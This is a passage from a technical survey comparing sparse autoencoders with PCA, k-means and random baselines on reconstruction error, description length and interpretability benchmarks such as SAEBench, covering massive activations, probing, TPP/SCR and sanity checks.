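If PCA keeps all $d$ components, it reconstructs every activation perfectly. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight measures for SAEs, includes a baseline of this kind, which fits PCA to 200 million activations and treats every component as an atom. Its L0 is about $d$, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B, whereas the paper's SAEs use roughly 20 to 1,000 atoms per token. The opposite extreme is the lookup table described earlier, with one atom for every activation and an L0 of 1. We learn little about the network from either extreme. Between them, the better method depends on whether the comparison fixes the number of atoms, active coefficients, parameters, training tokens or bits.

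### Equal numbers of atoms

Suppose PCA and an SAE both have $m$ atoms, with $m$ no larger than $d$. Every SAE reconstruction is the offset $b$ plus a weighted sum of the atoms, so all the reconstructions lie in one affine subspace of at most $m$ dimensions. PCA with $m$ components finds the best such subspace for squared error and replaces each activation with the nearest point in it. So no SAE with $m$ atoms can have a lower squared error, whatever its encoder. This argument only requires the decoder to be linear, so it extends the earlier result about linear autoencoders.

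For example, PCA with 768 components would reconstruct activations better than the 768-atom SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2, because the SAE uses only about 35 atoms per token. When a dictionary has more than $d$ atoms, PCA is still limited to $d$ components, but these already reconstruct the activations exactly. Matching the number of atoms is therefore uninformative, because PCA is guaranteed to win or tie.

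### Equal numbers of active coefficients

Delisle and Tan matched the number of active coefficients instead. They took activations from the middle layers of nine language models and measured the error outside the first principal component (PC1), for reasons explained below. They compared three methods, each using 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token. Adaptive PCA picks the 64 components with the largest squared coefficients for each token. The third method is a TopK SAE with $m = 4d$ and $k = 64$.

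| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 |

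The numbers are fractions of variance unexplained (FVU), so lower is better. The SAE has the lowest error in every model, even though its 64 coefficients also have to reconstruct PC1 and those of the two PCA baselines don't.

Adaptive PCA uses the same atoms as PCA but chooses among them for each token, as an SAE does. In GPT-2, this choice closes 45% of the reconstruction gap between fixed PCA and the SAE. The share ranges from 23% in Pythia-6.9B to 57% in Pythia-70M. A good part of the SAE's advantage over ordinary PCA therefore comes from using different atoms for different tokens, which doesn't require an overcomplete dictionary.

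The rest of the gap could come from better atom directions or from more atoms. One of Delisle and Tan's control experiments on GPT-2 helps separate these. In a slightly different setup, halving the standard SAE's dictionary to 1,536 atoms raised its FVU from 0.149 to 0.176, and doubling the dictionary to 6,144 lowered the FVU to 0.131. The half-size SAE has about as many atoms as adaptive PCA effectively does, since a nonnegative code needs two atoms per signed axis, but its error is only about half of adaptive PCA's. Most of the remaining advantage in GPT-2 therefore seems to come from the directions of the atoms, and less from their number.

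### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan treated PC1 separately because of *massive activations*, unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Early MLP layers produce these values, which draw the model's attention to the affected tokens. Massive activations also put most of the variance along a single direction, so PC1 accounts for 69% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models above.

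If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the total error splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Here "content" means everything outside PC1. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the content error is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the total error.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
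|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside PC1. Of all nine models, it has the best total score and the worst score outside PC1. The total score also makes different methods look more alike than they are. In GPT-2, with PC1 included, fixed PCA explains about 98.3% of the variance and the SAE explains 99.6%, so both look nearly perfect, although PCA's error outside PC1 is almost four times as large as the SAE's.

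Published scores can have the same problem, depending on how the evaluation treats large activations. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU on the original activations but only 1.03 times after normalizing each token's activation. Leaving out the first token can also help, reducing PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

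PC1 also explains why the atoms with the largest effect on a model's predictions differ so much between training runs. As described earlier, a TopK SAE can build PC1 from several tilted atoms whose sideways parts cancel. Suppose two unit-length atoms lie at an angle $\theta$ on either side of PC1 and together reconstruct a component of length $a$. Removing both leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Removing only one leaves

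$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}$$

At 80 degrees, removing one atom of the pair produces 8.3 times the error from removing both, because the other atom's sideways part no longer cancels. Each atom therefore looks very important when researchers zero it out, although another run could use a different pair. In GPT-2, about 46% of randomly chosen atoms had a match in another run, compared with 6% of the 50 most important atoms.

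Delisle and Tan fixed this by removing PC1 before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the models where important atoms had been less reproducible than average, the share of the top 50 atoms with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error also fell in all nine models, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% in the others. One reason is that the standard SAEs in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active atoms on PC1 for tokens with massive activations.

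The modified SAE has a small advantage because it uses a PC1 coefficient in addition to its usual 64. With 63 coefficients plus PC1, it retained 68–80% of the improvement in three smaller models and 99% in Qwen, so most of the gain doesn't come from the extra coefficient.

It seems best to report total FVU alongside content FVU, though, because the model's predictions depend on PC1. Removing the contribution of a group of 141 atoms along PC1 raised Qwen's loss by 6.1 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). The two measures can also rank methods differently. Rescaling Qwen's activations before training so that their variance was more even across directions lowered the SAE's content error by 39% but made its total error 2.4 times as large.

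### The cost of naming the active atoms

Matching L0 leaves out a cost. Fixed PCA always uses the same components, so a list of 64 numbers fully describes its reconstruction. An SAE's 64 numbers mean nothing without a record of which atoms they belong to. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ atoms out of $m$, so naming the choice takes

$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k}$$

bits if all choices are equally likely. For GPT-2, with 8 bits per coefficient:

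| Method | Naming the atoms | Coefficients | Total bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA, 64 components | 0 | 512 | 512 |
| Adaptive PCA, 64 of 768 | 314 | 512 | 826 |
| SAE, 64 of 3,072 | 444 | 512 | 956 |

Almost half of the SAE's 956-bit code only identifies which atoms are active. The same number of bits could encode 119 coefficients with fixed PCA or 75 with adaptive PCA.

Delisle and Tan didn't test these larger PCA budgets, but their results limit how much the extra coefficients could help. The first 64 components after PC1 explain 45.5% of the content variance, an average of 0.71% each. PCA orders components by variance, so none of the next 55 can explain more than this average. With 119 coefficients, fixed PCA would therefore have an FVU of at least 0.15. A similar argument, applied token by token, gives adaptive PCA an FVU of at least 0.25. The SAE's FVU of 0.141 is lower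 than both, so in GPT-2 the SAE reconstructs better even with the same number of bits. The actual PCA errors would probably be well above these minimums, since later components explain less than earlier ones.

The bound for fixed PCA also favors the SAE in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It's too loose to show whether the SAE or fixed PCA does better in the other five models.

The comparison depends on the assumed precision. At 16 bits per coefficient, identifying which atoms are used takes a smaller share of the SAE's total bits, and that total would encode only 91 PCA coefficients. At 7 bits it would encode 127, and the lower limit on fixed PCA's error falls to about 0.10, which is too low to settle the comparison. Using the same number of bits for every coefficient also disadvantages PCA, because its later components vary less and need fewer bits for the same absolute accuracy.

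The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary. The SAE's atoms contain about 2.4 million numbers, compared with about 91,000 for 119 PCA components. At 16 bits per number, storage adds 7.5 bits per token for the SAE and 0.3 for PCA when spread over 5 million tokens, which hardly matters. It becomes significant over 100,000 tokens, where it adds about 377 bits per token for the SAE and 15 for PCA.

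### Description length as a common currency

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) develops this kind of accounting into a general way to choose between dictionaries. In its setup, a receiver must reconstruct a network's activations to within some tolerance. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each activation. The total number of bits sent is the *description length*, and the best dictionary is the one with the shortest description length among those that meet the tolerance.

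Their approximate upper limit for one code is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per coefficient. It charges for each active atom's name separately, which includes the cost of putting the atoms in a particular order. The order doesn't matter, so the formula is generous. For 64 of 3,072 atoms, it gives 741 bits for the names instead of 444.

They apply it to a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 atoms, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per coefficient, and get 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For the sparse extreme, they imagine a dictionary with a separate atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and calculate 13,993 bits. This last figure appears to be a mistake, because naming one of $50{,}257^{128}$ sequences takes 1,999 bits and the formula adds 7 for the coefficient, which gives 2,006. (Multiplying 1,999 by 7 gives 13,993.)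 The SAE's code is still the shortest, but by a much smaller margin than in the paper, at least before counting the bits needed to store the impossibly large dictionary.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing. Fixed PCA with about 200 components would also take 1,405 bits, so comparing its error with the SAE's would be more informative.

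Description length can also show when extra atoms are wasteful, which L0 can't. Suppose 10% of texts are French, 10% are legal, and the two are independent. With one atom for each concept, an efficient code that encodes each atom separately takes an average of 0.938 bits per text, ignoring how strongly the concepts are active. Using three atoms that are never active together, for French only, legal only and French legal text, lowers the average L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but increases the description length to 0.954 bits. If instead half of the French texts are legal, the three-atom code takes only 0.859 bits, so the atom for French legal text is worth adding. Minimizing L0 would favor three atoms in both cases.

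Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on the MNIST digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error and rounded the coefficients to about 5 bits. Narrow SAEs with many active atoms learned small fragments of digits, some similar to PCA components. Very wide and sparse SAEs learned nearly whole digits. SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest description, and their atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because strokes are a natural way to describe digits, and the SAEs were not explicitly trained to find them. But MNIST is one small dataset, and language has no equally obvious correct set of atoms.

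The method also depends on a chosen tolerance, and a different tolerance may favor a different dictionary. Finding the shortest description requires training many SAEs. A short code isn't necessarily readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each atom separately. Any method with a linear decoder meets their formal version of this condition, so PCA meets it whether or not people can understand its components.

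*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also treats SAEs as compressors, but leaves the decoder out of the description length because sender and receiver share it. It then uses the number of active atoms as a proxy for the length of the code. Additional atoms then add no bits for storing the dictionary or for identifying which atoms are active, so a wider dictionary can only look better.

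### Clustering with one active atom

K-means is a useful check on SAEs because it uses only one atom per activation. In early 2025, Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research tried it on two layers of Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. He used 4,096 and 16,384 clusters to match the dictionary sizes of the available SAEs.

In his first results, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 did as well. After other researchers pointed out problems, he corrected two errors. He had forgotten to subtract the mean when computing the variance, which had raised his scores by 3 to 8 points. He had also used a different definition of explained variance from the one used for the SAE scores, which mattered more for the comparison.

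The usual FVU divides the average squared error by the average squared distance from the mean. The evaluation code for the SAEs instead divided each token's squared error by its squared distance from the mean and then averaged the ratios. Suppose one token has a squared distance of 100 and a squared error of 1, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The usual FVU is $1.5/101$, or about 0.015, while the average of the two ratios is 0.255. The usual definition gives most of the weight to tokens far from the mean, such as those with massive activations, while averaging the ratios can give a lot of weight to tokens very close to the mean. For the SAEs Heimersheim examined, the two measures were roughly proportional within a layer, so either works for ranking SAEs there, but comparing a value of one with a value of the other can mislead.

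Using the usual definition of variance explained for both methods, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance. Ordinary SAEs did about as well, and better SAEs often explained more than 90%. Heimersheim concluded that the result was "neither evidence in favour of SAEs nor against."

The k-means scores could probably improve, since 1 million training tokens spread over 16,384 clusters gives an average of only 61 tokens per cluster. But Heimersheim suspected that the SAEs were weak too. He also tentatively found that k-means explained 70–85% of the variance of random data, though he hadn't checked the code and told readers not to trust the number. If the number is right, the random data can't have been spread equally in all directions, because a single atom out of 16,384 would then explain only about 4% of the variance, by the earlier estimate. If a few directions held most of the variance, k-means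 would score well even on data with no concepts in it.

He also tried a hybrid that first applies PCA and then clusters what is left. The total number of atoms stays the same, and L0 is the number of PCA components plus one. In the later of the two layers, with 4,096 atoms, it did as follows:

| PCA components | Clusters | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 1 | 72.0% |
| 10 | 4,086 | 11 | 76.0% |
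| 50 | 4,046 | 51 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 3,996 | 101 | 86.0% |
| 200 | 3,896 | 201 | 91.4% |

Heimersheim judged the hybrid roughly equal to ordinary SAEs. This is quite a strong result for such a simple method, since it uses the same number of atoms and active coefficients as the SAEs. The hybrid would compare even better if measured in bits. With an L0 of 51 and 8 bits per coefficient, it needs about 420 bits per token because it has to identify only one cluster, while an SAE with 51 of 4,096 atoms active needs about 800.

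*SplInterp* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect strong competition from hybrids. A standard SAE divides activation space into regions according to which atoms are active, and applies a different affine map in each. The most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder would give each region its own mean and principal components. An SAE can't do this because it has to reuse the same atoms in many regions, but that reuse is what allows an atom to mean the same thing in different contexts. With 4,096 regions and ten components in each, the more accurate method would have 40,960 component directions. It would score better on reconstruction even though none of those directions would have to mean anything outside its own region.

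### Parameters, training data and encoders

PCA with all its components stores $d^2$ numbers, because the same vectors serve as encoder and decoder. An SAE with $m = 4d$ and a separate encoder stores about $8d^2$. With only $d^2$ parameters, the SAE would have $d/2$ atoms and would reconstruct worse than PCA, by the subspace argument above. Matching parameter counts is therefore almost as uninformative as matching atoms, at least for standard SAEs.

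The number of parameters doesn't have to grow so quickly with the number of atoms, though. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests decoders in which each atom has only a few learned values. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary atom has 512 values, and using 200, 50 or 7 instead reduces the total by factors of 2.6, 10 and 73. Reconstruction gets worse as the atoms get sparser, but even the smallest version preserves much of the model's performance. With 50 values per atom, an SAE decoder could have over 5,000 atoms, about ten times the dimension, and use no more parameters than the $512^2$ of a full PCA. Such an SAE could compete with PCA on parameters as well as on active coefficients.

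Training data is harder to match fairly because the methods need different amounts. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, PCA used 1 million activations, while the SAEs trained on 5 million and went through them about 16 times. PCA only has to estimate a covariance matrix, so more data would probably change its results little. Limiting the SAE to 1 million activations would match the data but would mostly measure how badly an undertrained SAE performs.

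Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms on the same 500 million tokens. Larger dictionaries generally preserved more of the model's performance, but training compute grows in proportion to the number of atoms, so the largest SAEs used about 16 times as much as the smallest. Training the smaller SAEs for longer might remove some of this advantage, but probably not most of it, since many of the scores were already close to their final values after 50 million tokens.

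The methods also differ in how well they compute codes, which the scores above don't show. PCA's encoder is optimal for its atoms, and so is adaptive PCA's choice of the largest coefficients, because the components are perpendicular. An SAE's one-pass encoder is not optimal. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that optimizing the codes after training increases the variance that an SAE explains. The SAE scores therefore understate what the dictionaries could do with a better encoder. The same paper finds that the size of a larger SAE's error on each token can be predicted from a smaller SAE's errors, so some tokens stay difficult as the dictionary grows.

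### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

All these measures treat a given amount of squared error as equally bad wherever it occurs, but the model may be sensitive to some directions and ignore others. A more direct test is to run the model on the reconstructions, as Bricken and colleagues did. Karvonen and colleagues report the result as the *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

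$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal cross-entropy loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when those activations are all set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means it does no better than setting the activations to zero. PCA with all its components scores 1 because it reconstructs the activations exactly.

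This score has the weak baseline that Bricken and colleagues warned about. Delisle and Tan report the increase in loss instead. For Pythia-6.9B, their SAE raises the loss from 2.97 to 3.20 nats per token. If setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.8, about what random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give, the loss recovered would be 97%. But on the same text, Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.19 without any SAE. So an SAE that would score 97% makes the larger model slightly worse than a model about a fifth of its size, even though it replaces only one layer's activations.

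The increase in loss also doesn't closely track reconstruction error. The Qwen SAE has a higher content FVU than the Pythia-6.9B SAE (0.33 compared with 0.28), but it raises the loss by only 0.12 nats, about half as much. Handling PC1 separately lowered Pythia-6.9B's content error by only 1.9% but reduced the damage to its predictions by 10.6%. In Qwen, it reduced the damage by 44%.

Delisle and Tan report these increases only for SAEs. In GPT-2, fixed PCA leaves about four times as much content error as the SAE, but how much this would worsen the model's predictions depends on how much the model relies on the directions PCA drops.

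## Comparing interpretability scores between large and small dictionaries

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still be useless to someone who can't tell what its atoms represent. Researchers also score the atoms by testing whether a language model can describe an atom, whether a few atoms can identify a known concept, and whether removing a few atoms erases one concept but leaves others intact. Dictionary size affects all of these scores, but not always in the same direction.

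### Describing atoms in words

*Automated interpretability* uses one language model to describe an atom and another to test the description. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 atoms that aren't dead and record where each is active in 2 million tokens of text. They show GPT-4o mini some texts that activate an atom, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description. A judge model receives the description and 14 other texts in random order. Two are among the texts that activate the atom most strongly, two are sampled from the rest of the texts that activate it, with stronger examples more likely to be chosen, and ten are random. The judge predicts which texts activate the atom, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

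If none of the random texts activates the atom, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 71%. Scores on this test therefore fall in the top part of the scale, so a gap of 0.02 matters more than it seems to.

Dictionary size affects interpretability scores by changing how often atoms are active. At a fixed L0, the average atom in a dictionary of $m$ atoms is active on a fraction $L_0/m$ of tokens. For an L0 of 100, that is 4.3% with 2,304 atoms but only 0.15% with 65,536. Rarely active atoms tend to be narrow, which makes them easy to describe. An atom that is active only on the word "denominator" will get a nearly perfect score, while one for formal tone may not. At the extreme, every atom in a lookup table is easy to describe. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rose with dictionary size. Some of the increase may reflect clearer concepts, since hedging affects small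 SAEs more, but the score doesn't distinguish clearer concepts from narrower ones.

The random texts also make the test lenient. If an atom responds only to French contracts and the description mentions only French, the judge will still do well, because few random texts are French.

### Finding a known concept

*Sparse probing* tests atoms the way Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons. Karvonen and colleagues start with a labeled concept, such as a text's language or the profession in a short biography. They average each atom's coefficient over a text's tokens and pick the $k$ atoms whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a linear classifier on those $k$ averages and report its accuracy on new texts. They use 35 yes-or-no tasks and focus on $k = 1$.

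A larger dictionary has more atoms to compare with a target direction, so its best match tends to be closer even if the atoms are random. In 768 dimensions, a random atom typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with a fixed target direction. The best absolute cosine is about 0.12 among 768 random atoms and about 0.15 among 16,384. By the earlier estimate for pure noise, this maximum grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln m}$, where $m$ is the number of atoms.

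Even cosines this small can matter for classification. Suppose the texts with and without a concept form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centers are 8 apart. A classifier that uses the concept's direction is almost never wrong, while one that uses a typical random atom is right 56% of the time. The best of 768 random atoms gives 68%, and the best of 16,384 gives 73%. This advantage remains on new texts because the selected atom actually overlaps with the concept.

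Splitting a concept across several atoms lowers the scores of large dictionaries. If ten atoms each cover a different tenth of the French texts, the best single atom finds only 10% of them. With equally many French and other texts, its accuracy is 55%, even if it never makes a false detection. Five such atoms together reach 75%. A dictionary of precise, narrow atoms can score badly at $k = 1$ even when all ten atoms together represent the concept perfectly.

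### Removing a concept

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether separate concepts have separate atoms. Karvonen and colleagues take texts from several classes, such as biographies of accountants, dentists and filmmakers, and train a linear classifier for each class on the model's activations. For each class, they find the $N$ atoms that contribute most to its classifier and set them to zero. If $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after removing the atoms for class $i$, the score is

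$$S = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If removing the "dentist" atoms lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 30 points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 5, the dentist class contributes 0.25. Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the removal, so any part of a concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the activation.

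Here the number of removed atoms stays fixed as the dictionary grows. If ten atoms share a concept, removing them erases it, but if a hundred share it equally, removing ten erases only a tenth of it. With PCA, a large $N$ can remove too much. Removing 500 of 2,304 components deletes over a fifth of the dimensions, which is likely to damage every classifier. A PCA component can also indicate dentists in one direction and filmmakers in the other, so zeroing it hurts both classifiers and lowers the score.

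A related metric, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), uses a classifier trained on biased data in which, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. It measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the atoms most related to gender.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran these measures five times each on two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B:

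| Measure | 16,384 atoms | 65,536 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.756 | 0.722 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.871 | 0.852 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| TPP, 10 atoms removed | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| TPP, 500 atoms removed | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| SCR, 10 atoms removed | 0.287 | 0.174 |

The larger SAE has atoms that are easier to describe, but it does worse on most of the other measures. This is only one pair of SAEs, and they may differ in L0, but Karvonen and colleagues saw the same pattern for descriptions, TPP and SCR across the Gemma Scope sizes. Someone who reported only one measure could make either size look better.

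### Which atoms count

A score for 1,000 sampled atoms is fairly precise. Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.004 between repeats. With 200 atoms it was 0.010, so two single scores would have to differ by roughly 0.03 for the difference to be meaningful. The setup also affects the score. The SAE with 16,384 atoms scored 0.820 in the standard setup and 0.790 in a cheaper one, a larger difference than that between the two SAEs in the table.

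Uniform sampling also gives every atom the same weight, however often it is active. Suppose 90% of a dictionary's atoms are rare and readable, and the other 10% are unreadable but active 50 times as often. About 90% of the sampled atoms will be readable, but only about 15% of the atoms active on a typical token will be readable.

Leaving out dead atoms is reasonable, since there is nothing to describe, but the score then covers fewer than the stated $m$ atoms. Very rare atoms can also be excluded. An atom that is active once per million tokens will be active about twice in 2 million tokens, which is too few for the four positive test examples. Larger dictionaries usually have more such atoms, so their scores may cover a smaller share of the dictionary.

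PCA and ICA components are nonzero on practically every token, so an evaluator has to choose a threshold for counting them as active, and also whether to score the positive and negative sides together or separately. If one side of a component responds to legal text and the other to recipes, ranking texts by absolute value mixes the two and makes the component look uninterpretable. Scoring only the positive side misses what the negative side responds to. Treating each side as a separate unit, as Liu and Han do when they label ICA components, seems fairest, since a ReLU SAE would also use two atoms.

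### Weak activations and unexplained variance

Automated scores also depend on the quality of the descriptions that the first model writes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this by testing a judge on the texts directly. The judge sees four texts that activate an atom and one that doesn't, and has to pick the one that doesn't, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the atom's activation range, so the test can score weak and strong activations separately.

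Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges for 56 atoms from SAEs for a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They were less accurate on weak activations, but still well above chance. A third of the atoms scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.84, so a language model can probably replace human judges here.

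In another version, all five texts activated the atom, but one came from a different part of its activation range. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd text up to 51% of the time, so what an atom indicates seems to depend on how strongly it activates. Tests that use mostly strong examples don't measure this. They probably overstate the interpretability of PCA components more than that of SAE atoms, because most of a PCA component's values are close to zero and the top examples represent little of its behavior.

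None of these scores measures how much of the activation the readable atoms explain. If ten of PCA's 768 components are readable and explain 60% of the variance, PCA will still score poorly on an average over components. Conversely, an SAE can have mostly readable atoms while a few unreadable ones do most of the reconstruction. A better test would predict each atom's coefficients from its description, put the predictions back into the model and measure how much worse the model performs. Tigges and colleagues ran a test of this kind on neurons, with fairly good results for strong activations. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt with SAEs had mostly negative results.

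### SAEs with random parts

If these measures detect real concepts, an SAE that couldn't learn any should score badly on them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct L0.

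When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were far more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The second result is less bad than it sounds. Given the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 7–9% of directions account for 50–59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The task is also harder than the ones SAEs usually face. The compressed-sensing product $k \ln(m/k)$ is about 102 for 100 dimensions here, compared with 248 for 768 dimensions in the earlier GPT-2 example. Still, TopK succeeded in the first setting, so recovery was possible there,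 and one could not tell from the variance explained that the other three had failed.

The second test used SAEs with 73,728 atoms, trained on Gemma 2 2B with some parts kept random. One version had a fixed random decoder and another a fixed random encoder. In a third, atoms could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The table shows results for BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active atoms per token over a batch instead of the number on each token. Editing measures whether swapping coefficients can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

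| Version (L0 = 160) | Variance explained | Probing, $k = 1$ | Probing, $k = 5$ | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The average interpretability score over 200 atoms was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the version that stayed near its random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

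The claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline comes close on every measure. The headline comparison uses one baseline for probing and another for reconstruction and editing. In the paper's own significance tests, trained SAEs were better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The best baseline is also much less random than its name suggests. An atom that starts perpendicular to a concept can turn 37 degrees toward it within the 0.8 limit, reaching a cosine of 0.6 with it. The best of 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.09 by chance. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31, lowered the variance explained to 0.69 but lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64.

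In one check, Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder so that every atom pointed in another atom's direction, and the SAE's probing and interpretability scores stayed practically unchanged. This explains much of the rest of the results, because these scores depend only on when atoms are active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, so it should score well.

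The random encoder is therefore the relevant baseline for these two measures, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its atoms had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Its probing score of 0.64 is about the same as the 0.65 Karvonen and colleagues got from single coordinates of the residual stream, so 32 times as many candidates doesn't seem to have helped much.

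Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights and a matched L0. It scored far below the trained SAE on TPP, SCR and editing. Its interpretability score was 0.694, no better than always answering "no", compared with 0.790 for the trained SAE. Its probing accuracy at $k = 5$ was 0.744, compared with 0.858. When comparing PCA with SAEs, each score therefore needs a random baseline of the same size and sparsity, because a probing accuracy of 0.74 can look good even though random weights can achieve it.

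### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin's audit mainly tested whether SAEBench's scores track SAE quality at all. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 atoms, on artificial activations with 16,384 known directions. Chanin then matched each SAE's atoms to the true directions and used the average cosine similarity as the measure of its true quality.

Sparse probing tracked this quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 at $k = 16$ on tasks the SAEs could be expected to solve. TPP with 10 atoms removed had a correlation of about zero with quality. A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and with 500 atoms removed, SCR's correlation with quality was −0.64. On Gemma 2 2B, both TPP and SCR scores with 500 atoms removed got worse as training went on. Chanin recommends using neither metric, which seems right. These results weaken any argument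 against large dictionaries that depends on TPP or SCR.

The other measures are better at detecting large differences than small ones. Their rankings of four very different SAEs broadly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the average was 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the similar SAEs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

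Noise is probably a smaller problem when comparing PCA with an SAE, because the two differ so much. Bias is the bigger worry, and the audit provides little evidence about it. Apart from the repeat runs on published SAEs, Chanin compared SAEs of equal size, and none of the dictionaries had signed or dense codes. Probing may track quality among SAEs and still be biased toward either PCA or SAEs when comparing the two.

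### When atoms and true concepts differ in number

Even on artificial data with known concepts, the score depends on the number of atoms. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined the usual measures using representations they constructed by formula, so any misleading score had to come from the measure.

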